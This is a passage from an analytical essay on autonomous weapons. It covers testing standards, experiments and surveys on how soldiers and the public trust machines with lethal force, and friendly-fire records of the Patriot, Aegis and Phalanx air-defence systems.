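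She uses the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists, to show why both layers matter. The target coordinates were wrong, partly because of faulty maps, and the review that should have caught the error failed. The satellite-guided bomb went to the coordinates it was given, so no amount of testing the bomb would have helped.

Cummings gives the Tomahawk cruise missile as an example of a weapon that already passes, since it hits mapped, stationary targets more accurately than a pilot can. But people choose each Tomahawk's target in advance, so under the American and Geneva definitions it is not an autonomous weapon when used this way. When a weapon searches for its targets, people at the strategic layer can certify only a class of targets and an area. The design layer then has to cover everything they leave open, and Cummings concedes that engineers do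 not know how to test for that. In 2019 they could not predict when a vision system would misidentify an object, such as a school bus lying on its side. Vision systems have improved greatly since then, but the experiments of 2026 show that a system that scores high in one setting can still score far lower in another.

The standard of "better than humans" is also hard to apply. Suppose that human crews select a wrong target in 1 of every 1,000 engagements of a certain kind. By the 3/n rule, a machine would need 3,000 trials without a failure to show that it does better. A machine that failed once in 2,000 engagements, half the human rate, would pass this test only 22% of the time. Examiners could allow some failures and run more trials, but they would still need to know the human rate, which armed forces rarely measure in comparable conditions. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018) suggests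 that armed forces should record how existing weapons perform when humans make the decisions, to allow a comparison.

An average error rate doesn't measure how likely many weapons are to make the same mistake at once. Every copy of a classifier has the same weak points, whereas human crews make different mistakes from one another. A thousand munitions could have a lower average error rate than a thousand crews and still all mistakenly strike the same kind of bus on one foggy morning.

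Some objections would remain however good the tests became. If Sauer is right about opposing machines, two certified weapons might still escalate a clash in a way that neither examiner could have tested. Sauer's article also quotes a 2016 statement in which the ICRC doubted whether human control during development and deployment could make up for minimal control while the weapon selects and attacks targets. Certification strengthens control at the earlier stages, so it answers this doubt only where little unexpected happens in the later ones.

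Lewis, who worked at an American naval research centre, would build safeguards into the whole military operation. He describes how international forces in Afghanistan reduced civilian casualties by changing orders, planning and surveillance, so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. If tests show that a machine has a particular weakness, an army can compensate in the same way by changing other parts of the operation.

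Under this approach, a certificate would resemble a pilot's licence that is valid only for certain aircraft and weather. For the radar munition, it might cover one version of the signal library, open country, and areas where intelligence staff have found no civilian transmitters with similar signals in the past day. The examiners could vouch for the munition's error rate under those conditions. The commander would have to establish whether the conditions held at the box on the map on the morning of the launch.

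## Experiments and surveys on how people trust machines with force

A certificate protects civilians only if the commander trusts it neither too much nor too little. An officer might send the radar munition over a town because it did well in the desert, or leave it in its crate after hearing about one accident. Psychologists have long studied both mistakes, but until recently few of their experiments concerned weapons.

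### Trust that fits the machine

People overtrust a machine when they rely on it more than its performance justifies. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, when an operator acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, when an operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Undertrust often appears as algorithm aversion, when people reject a machine's advice despite having evidence that it performs better than they do. Both mistakes have led to deaths. Crews' reliance on automated settings contributed to two fatal Patriot missile accidents in 2003, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct information from their combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner (Kahn et al., 2026).

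Calibrated trust has to change with the situation. Suppose a classifier's proposals are right 99% of the time in the desert and 60% of the time in a town. A crew that accepts 90% of its proposals in both places trusts it slightly too little in the desert and far too much in the town.

Many armed forces rely on a person who approves each strike to catch the machine's errors. Suppose decision-support software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who approves 8% of the wrong proposals lets 4 through, and one who approves 60% lets 30 through. This rate depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the software, not just on the reviewer's overall accuracy. Someone who recognises 95% of vehicles correctly, but mistakes cranes for launchers in fog as the software does, will approve most of the 50. A less accurate reviewer with a view from another angle may catch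 more of them. A reviewer who rejects 20% of the 950 correct proposals also prevents 190 justified strikes.

A reviewer can also start to make the same errors as the machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports an experiment in which people who had classified items with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the help stopped. They also applied the bias to ambiguous items. An analyst who learned to recognise launchers by watching software label them might therefore be a poor check on that software.

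### Cadets who received wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues say their experiment provides the first direct evidence of its kind on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten test rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation supposedly from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters made the recommendation right or wrong at random. They also told the cadets either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that its testing and training were still under way.

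The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from an earlier run of the same experiment, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They focused on the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The margins of error (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians) do not overlap.

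Military education may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish that. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment for practice scores may not remove the whole effect. The civilians also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets chose to participate.

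More of the cadets than the civilians found AI exciting and saw benefits in it, but the cadets were more sceptical of its accuracy. Cadets who disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while among civilians those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that undertrust was much more common than overtrust. This is doubtful, because the 45% probably includes many rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. The paper describes the 516 cadet rounds in this analysis as ones in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would have received only about 524 pieces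 of AI advice in those rounds, whether or not it agreed with their first answer.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Civilians of the same age hardly reacted to the information about testing. The researchers take the cadets' reaction as a sign of calibrated trust. It does show that cadets pay attention to test results, which they must do for a certificate to be useful. But the advisers were wrong half the time however they were described, so the cadets were relying on a description that was unrelated to the quality of the advice. A commander would make the same mistake by relying on a munition's "extensively tested" label when sending it somewhere unlike the test range.

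### A little knowledge of AI

The earlier experiment had 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people changed their answers after receiving advice, and compared this with an index of their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience with AI. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers 20% of the time when the advice came from an AI. The rate rose to 25% for people with a modest background in AI, then fell to 16% for those at the top.

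Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The curve measures reliance rather than overtrust, because the advice was right as often as it was wrong and changing an answer could improve it. Background knowledge did seem to help people who had done badly during practice choose when to change their answers. About half of the changes by those with little background knowledge were corrections, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. The high-knowledge end of the curve may be based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

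Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers after 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. An army that gives its crews a short introduction to AI might therefore raise their reliance on it without improving their judgement, unless it also trains them to recognise targets without help. This inference is tentative, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed and did not teach anyone about AI.

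### When people cannot check the answer

Participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had to rely on memory, whereas those in the aircraft experiments could compare what they saw with a guide. Each participant saw eight pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it was fallible, and it agreed or disagreed at random.

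| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions on firing that went against the first answer when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answers, and they became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement carried no information about the right answer. The robot's physical presence and appearance had little effect. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than its image on a screen. Online, people changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its opinions in a text box, and in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked and gestured.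 People were somewhat more reluctant to change their answers when they had first identified civilians.

The participants' mistake was to believe in the robot's ability without evidence, but following its advice was sensible given that belief. Online participants rated the robots as better at the task than themselves. Suppose a person who is right 72% of the time believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. If they disagree and their errors are independent, the chance that the robot is right is (0.28 × 0.80) ÷ (0.28 × 0.80 + 0.72 × 0.20), or about 61%, so the person should change the answer. Because the robot was guessing, the true chance was 28%. Nobody told the participants how accurate they or the robot were. Their only clue was that the robot disagreed with them in half of the twelve rounds, when two judges with those accuracies would be expected to disagree in four or five.

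Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see a machine's recommendation, which reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But their own participants had as much time as they wanted to choose an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. Thinking first is unlikely to help an analyst who has no independent information to think about. The aircraft experiments suggest that giving people a way to check the answer helps more, but they counted changes of answer differently, so the results cannot be compared directly.

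### Three months with a robot

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work with an adviser in a simulated command post for three months. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. At the end, each cadet was given an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill 6 million people in total, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill 4 million.

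After the adviser recommended the lowest total, 49% of the cadets with a robot adviser and 48% of those with a human one changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. About half of the 30 ended with their original choice. Because the groups were small, the true difference between robot and human advisers could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. The experiment had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they were asked again.

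The cadets did, however, write about the two kinds of adviser differently. Several questioned whether the robot could understand morality. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Cadets with a human adviser sometimes rejected his advice, and one called him an idiot, but none doubted that he was capable of moral reasoning. Yet the robot influenced about the same share of choices as the human did. Asking officers whether they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how far they will follow it.

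### What the experiments leave out

No lives were at stake in these experiments. The West Point cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, and Holbrook and colleagues emphasize that their task does not resemble real military target identification. Stress, fatigue and real danger might make people rely more on a machine or make them more careful. Cadets also do not represent experienced officers well, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and with mid- or late-career officers.

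The design of these experiments probably makes overtrust look smaller than it would be in service. The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas an army would field only a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct targets in a row has less reason to look hard at the next one. Participants also answered before they saw the advice, while decision-support software usually shows its proposal first. None of the experiments measured errors of omission, such as failing to notice a school that the software had not marked.

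These studies all tested how people respond to advice. Their largest gap is that none tested how commanders set limits before a launch. Researchers could test that decision by giving officers a weapon's test results, a map and a reconnaissance report, then changing the weather or the traffic to see whether the officers shrink the search area or cancel the mission. Until someone runs this experiment with serving officers, the claim that commanders can match their limits to a weapon's reliability has little direct experimental support. The existing results give some reason for hope because cadets responded to information about testing, but it is of some concern that they also responded when the information was irrelevant.

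### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed serving officers at his own college and the Naval War College about their trust in military technology that uses AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the main results. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024). Each read nine descriptions of a new military technology that uses AI in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation, and the number of civilians killed. Officers rated each technology from "strong distrust" to "strong trust", which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

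Fully autonomous technologies scored 0.59 on average, and those that shared control with humans scored 0.68. Maximum precision added 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation added 0.09 compared with none. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Technologies that killed the most civilians scored 0.31 lower than those that killed hardly any, more than three times the gap between full autonomy and shared control. Officers objected to autonomy more strongly when the technology carried out strikes. Whether China, Russia or an ally had the same technology made no clear difference.

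So officers would prefer a human to share control, but most did not reject autonomy outright, since 0.59 is above the middle of the scale. The survey also gave them the number of civilians the technology had killed, which no commander knows before a launch, so it is better evidence of which results would earn officers' trust than of how they would judge an untried weapon. One officer wanted strike systems without human oversight to be more than 95% accurate. But if targets are rare, a weapon that accurate could still raise far more false alarms than true ones.

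Younger people may be less demanding. Nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities answered the same kind of survey in November 2023. Lushenko found that they trusted these technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, particularly when those technologies contributed most to the mission. This fits poorly with the caution of the West Point cadets, but the trainees rated imaginary weapons, while the cadets performed a task.

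*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes another experiment at the two war colleges, which measured officers' trust in AI separately from their support for adopting it. Officers read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. Trust was lowest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, 18.8% below a comparison group. For battlefield decisions under machine oversight, the closest case to an autonomous weapon, officers supported adopting the technology significantly more than they trusted it.

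Officers may have good reasons for this. Someone who doubts that a weapon will work as promised may still want it if the enemy is faster, or if the alternative is to send pilots to their deaths. Lushenko suspects that officers also feel obliged to support weapons that their services' plans depend on. An armed force's willingness to buy or launch a weapon is therefore poor evidence that its officers consider it reliable.

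Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform reliably as expected, and notes that some scholars call this calibrated trust. But neither support nor trust measured in such a survey can show calibration, because an imaginary weapon has no actual error rate. A score of 0.59 could be too high, too low or right. To measure calibration, researchers would have to compare how often officers rely on a real system with how often it is right, under several sets of conditions.

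### What the public and expert panels want

Public opinion matters in the dispute because Sparrow bases his argument about respect partly on public revulsion, and Human Rights Watch appeals to the public conscience. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

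| Researchers' category | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

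Support was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones, and fell as the machine took over more of the task. Autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. Yet moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions only weakly predicted people's views of the other uses. The strongest predictor of overall support was believing that AI benefits society, followed by willingness to use military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some respondents may see military AI as dangerous but necessary, as some of the American officers seemed to.

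Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion "conditionally permissive". Autonomous killing ranked last of six in their results, which confirms that people single it out, as Sparrow and Human Rights Watch maintain, but does not show that it revolts them. The researchers asked about a "defense system" that destroys enemy units, without mentioning civilians or any limits on area, time or type of target. The results therefore cannot show whether limits set by a commander would change people's minds, which is what defenders of autonomous weapons care about most.

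Verdiesen and Dignum asked panels from the military, foreign policy, campaign groups and industry which values matter in the use of autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panels most consistently chose human oversight or control, predictability and accountability, but did not put numbers on the importance of each. A commander can do much to improve predictability and accountability before launch by restricting the weapon to places where the tests apply and recording who approved what. Oversight during the mission is harder because an enemy can jam the link it depends on.

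### Trusting a machine and trusting a soldier

Commanders routinely send soldiers out of sight with orders and let them choose whom to shoot. If that is acceptable, defenders of autonomous weapons can ask why a commander should not trust a well-tested machine in the same way. Horowitz and Kahn apply the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. Trust is a choice to rely on a particular person, often because of shared experience. Confidence comes from laws, norms and established standards, and requires no personal knowledge. An officer trusts a sergeant, for example, but has confidence in a parachute that a stranger packed. A commander who relies on an autonomous weapon has to do so mostly out of confidence in the people who built, tested and certified it.

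Suppose a sergeant has led fifty patrols without shooting at a civilian. By the 3/n rule, this record alone is no stronger evidence than the munition's fifty clean strikes. The officer relies on the sergeant much more than this record justifies because the officer knows a great deal about people in general. A person who recognises a bus in sunshine will recognise it lying on its side. The sergeant understands why killing a child would be terrible, can radio back that something looks wrong, and can refuse an order. The sergeant also has a conscience and could lose their career, so the officer has reason to expect care even in situations they have never discussed.

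None of this background knowledge applies to a learned classifier, yet people seem to use it anyway. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' online experiment rated even the machine with a text box at about 4 out of 5 for intelligence, and those who thought a robot more intelligent deferred to it more often. A commander can reasonably infer a new lieutenant's good judgement from signs of general intelligence, but making the same inference about a target classifier can lead the commander to expect common sense that it does not have.

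In other respects a commander can know far more about a machine than about a sergeant. Engineers can run its software on 30,000 recorded scenes overnight, reproduce a mistake exactly, and change one detail at a time to find the cause. No army could do that with a sergeant, who might also behave better while an inspector is watching. Ramos's platoon fired on the wrong location after twenty hours of fighting, and exercises are a limited guide to how people will act in that state. A munition does not get tired or want revenge, and it has no reason to hide its errors from investigators. Test results for one copy also apply to every other copy with the same software, while one sergeant's good record does not guarantee that the next sergeant will behave well.

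Whether an officer should rely more on a soldier or a munition therefore depends on the task. If a munition matches signals to a fixed library over empty desert, its test results may justify more confidence than an officer could have in a tired soldier. In a crowded town, much of what happens will be outside what the engineers tested, so the officer's general knowledge of people is a better guide than the test results. What an officer learns about a soldier also stays true for longer. A sergeant is much the same person after a month's leave, but a software update may change the mistakes a munition makes, and a crew that had learned when to doubt the old version would have to learn this again.

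## The record of automated air and missile defences

Air-defence crews have had more than forty years to learn when not to trust an automated weapon. The US Army fielded its Patriot missile batteries in 1984, a few years after the Phalanx gun was first deployed on ships. Aegis, which runs the radar and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, dates from the same period. Each system can find, classify and fire at a target by itself, and each has hit the wrong target. Investigators could often examine the wreckage and computer records and question the crew, so these systems provide the best-documented test of whether commanders can rely on a machine within set limits.

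### How they classify a track and when they fire

Patriot's computer classifies an object by comparing its speed, height and path with profiles of known threats, and by checking whether it answers a coded radio challenge called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that should reply automatically. An object that fits a threat profile and does not reply appears on the crew's screen as hostile.

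In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, and early studies found its firing rules too rigid for ambiguous cases there. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but that changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left operators no time to take part in each step. Crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and in Hawley's view the Army trusted the automatic mode far too much after the war.

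Aegis crews have more to configure. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, describes how operators write "doctrine statements", if-then rules that sort radar tracks by position, speed, heading and IFF reply. A rule might mark as hostile anything that flies low and fast towards the ship without a friendly reply. Crews write these rules before a deployment, using intelligence about likely threats, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region. Aegis could then fire without human approval, but the Navy requires a human decision and fits a keyed switch that disables the launchers. Montgomery found that operators distrusted automatic operation partly because they did not understand how the fixed rules they had written would interact.

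Phalanx has a simpler task. It checks whether an object is closing on the ship, could still hit it, and is moving at a speed between a set minimum and maximum. It sends no identification friend-or-foe (IFF) challenge, so protecting friendly aircraft depends largely on when the crew puts the gun into automatic mode.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in the first days of the 2003 Iraq war. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission. As the pilot began his descent, at just under 18,000 feet, the aircraft's path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. They had about one minute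 to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

The British inquiry found that the criteria in Patriot's computer were far too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, when they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. The US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

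The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was cut off, not that the battery fired by itself. The planners of the return route had not allowed for the Patriots' positions.

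A human approved this shot, so it was not an autonomous strike under the American and Geneva definitions. But the approval added little protection. The computer had used the missing IFF reply in classifying the track, so the crew's own challenge repeated a check that had already failed. A call to someone with a wider view of the airspace might have given the crew new information.

### The F/A-18

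After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. A launcher could not fire until someone made it ready again.

According to Hawley, on 2 April 2003 the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's defence ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the point where the missile should have been and detected a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30 (Riggs, 2004, *Blue On Blue*).

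Central Command's summary, as quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, differs on one point. It says a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that the coordination centre then recorded the jet's path as a missile track. If Hawley is right, the sensor data were false from the start, whereas in Central Command's version the battery and the centre both misclassified a real object.

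An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The new limit, standby, was also badly designed. It was meant to put a human decision before each launch, but batteries in automatic mode would fire once they were ordered to get ready. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

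The Air Force then imposed a much stricter limit, barring Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot launched nothing more in that campaign, and fortunately no more ballistic missiles came.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

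The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight interceptions as certain and the ninth as probable, and none of the missiles did damage.

The targets were not the hardest to intercept. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), the analyst Victoria Samson points out that Iraq fired slower missiles than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The board accepted that the ballistic missiles were slow but thought their short range made them somewhat demanding. The newest interceptor, the PAC-3, had an even shorter record. According to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, an Army officer credited it with intercepting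 two of the missiles, using four interceptors.

Patriot engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, so Patriot shot down one coalition aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The two rates differ so much because enemy missiles were rare. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, and Patriot had engaged them all and still shot down two friendly aircraft, only 0.2% of its engagements would have been mistakes. The board similarly said that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions of 2003.

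Neither rate is precise. With only 11 engagements, a 95% confidence interval for the share of mistakes runs from about 2% to 52%. The number of sorties is also an imperfect denominator, because some aircraft never came near a Patriot and others passed several. The board estimated that the 60 deployed batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

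The board identified three shortfalls: poor IFF, poor sharing of information between air-defence systems, and an operating method that left too much to the software. The encrypted IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. These failures matter most when many friendly aircraft are flying. If transponders failed to answer one in 100 challenges, and there were 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, 40 friendly aircraft would fail to answer for each enemy missile, so most tracks without a reply would be friendly.

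For other periods the evidence on successes is patchier. The US Navy keeps the error rate of the Aegis radar secret, according to Montgomery. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) cites a Navy chart showing more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces between October 2023 and December 2024. That indicates how busy the crews were, but not how many tracks they classified correctly. The cause of a friendly-fire loss can also remain uncertain for some time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American fighters in March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was the suspected cause, so the case is not sound evidence against Patriot.

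### Training people to watch a machine

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can do it reliably. People are bad at watching a machine for hours while nothing unusual happens, and an operator who has only been watching is slower to notice trouble and take over. A long run without failures makes this worse, because crews stop making checks that seem pointless. The laboratory studies of automation bias gave people something to do in every round, so they did not test the effects of long, uneventful monitoring.

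The Army had made the problem harder after 1991 by shortening training and putting less experienced people at the consoles, on the assumption that a more automated weapon needs less skill. Hawley argues that it needs more, because the machine handles the routine cases and leaves the operator the unusual ones, which require a deep understanding of how it classifies tracks. Crews instead practised fixed drills until they could perform them correctly, which made them rigid in the same way as the software. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

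He wants trainees to face difficult cases that teach them when to doubt the system. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. As of 2017, similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

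Hawley warned of such failures in a 1992 paper, so he has some stake in this explanation. However, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also blamed training that encouraged crews to trust the system. Hawley does not oppose automation. He thinks a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot, and that people who trust the machine too little could also lose the battle. But he is no longer sure what training would adequately prepare people to supervise such a weapon, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who relies on a human on the loop.

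### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. Crew members wrongly associated a military IFF code with the airliner's track and reported it as an F-14 fighter. The crew radioed warnings and got no reply. By Montgomery's account, the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

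The ship's computers recorded what the radar and IFF equipment received. The tapes show that the airliner transmitted a civilian code throughout, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that the plane was climbing, not descending, and flying more slowly than the crew thought. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had worked "exceptionally well" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*), though its displays could have been clearer. The Navy disciplined nobody, but it planned to modify the displays and test operators psychologically for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

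The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was eighteen miles away and had an older radar, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. Unlike the Vincennes, his ship was not in a gun battle. The Vincennes had better equipment, but its crew misread what the equipment showed.

Montgomery concludes that the passengers might have lived if the crew had relied on Aegis. That is true of relying on its data. It is less certain what Aegis would have done in an automatic mode, because that would have depended on the rules the crew had written. Under a rule to fire at anything that approached from Bandar Abbas and ignored warnings, Aegis might have killed the same people.

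A later Aegis case had nearly the opposite cause. In December 2024, after a day of strikes and Houthi counter-attacks in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier. The first crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and data link had been failing for weeks. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The captain took the jets for anti-ship missiles.

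Navy investigators blamed the captain, judging his decision wrong on the information he had, and found that his team had failed to correct him. After the first report that the ship was shooting at friendly aircraft, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was defending. The Navy later found the IFF software problem across its Aegis ships.

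The captain therefore faced much the same problem as the Patriot crew of 2003. A friendly aircraft did not identify itself, and nobody at the console knew that the equipment was at fault. Keeping a human in the loop did not prevent either mistake. If the sailors had known about the fault, they could have stopped treating the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of an enemy.

### Phalanx and the area behind the target

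The Phalanx gun is meant for attacks that leave no time to deliberate. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used it against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in about six seconds. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports that destroyers had shot down earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more. In early trials, the Navy fired several kinds of missile at an old destroyer carrying a prototype Phalanx, and the gun shot down all of them, according to NavWeaps.

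The Phalanx's accidents have come from other objects being in range. During a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx on an American ship hit a target drone and fired at it again as it fell. Some of the rounds struck the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. The gun had classified the drone correctly and was firing at its crew's intended target, but its settings did not account for the ship beyond the drone. The order for the radar munition also did not account for other objects in range.

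National Security Journal reports that Phalanx guns have also locked onto chaff, clouds of metal strips that friendly ships release to confuse enemy missiles. The sensor detects a real object, but the system misclassifies it.

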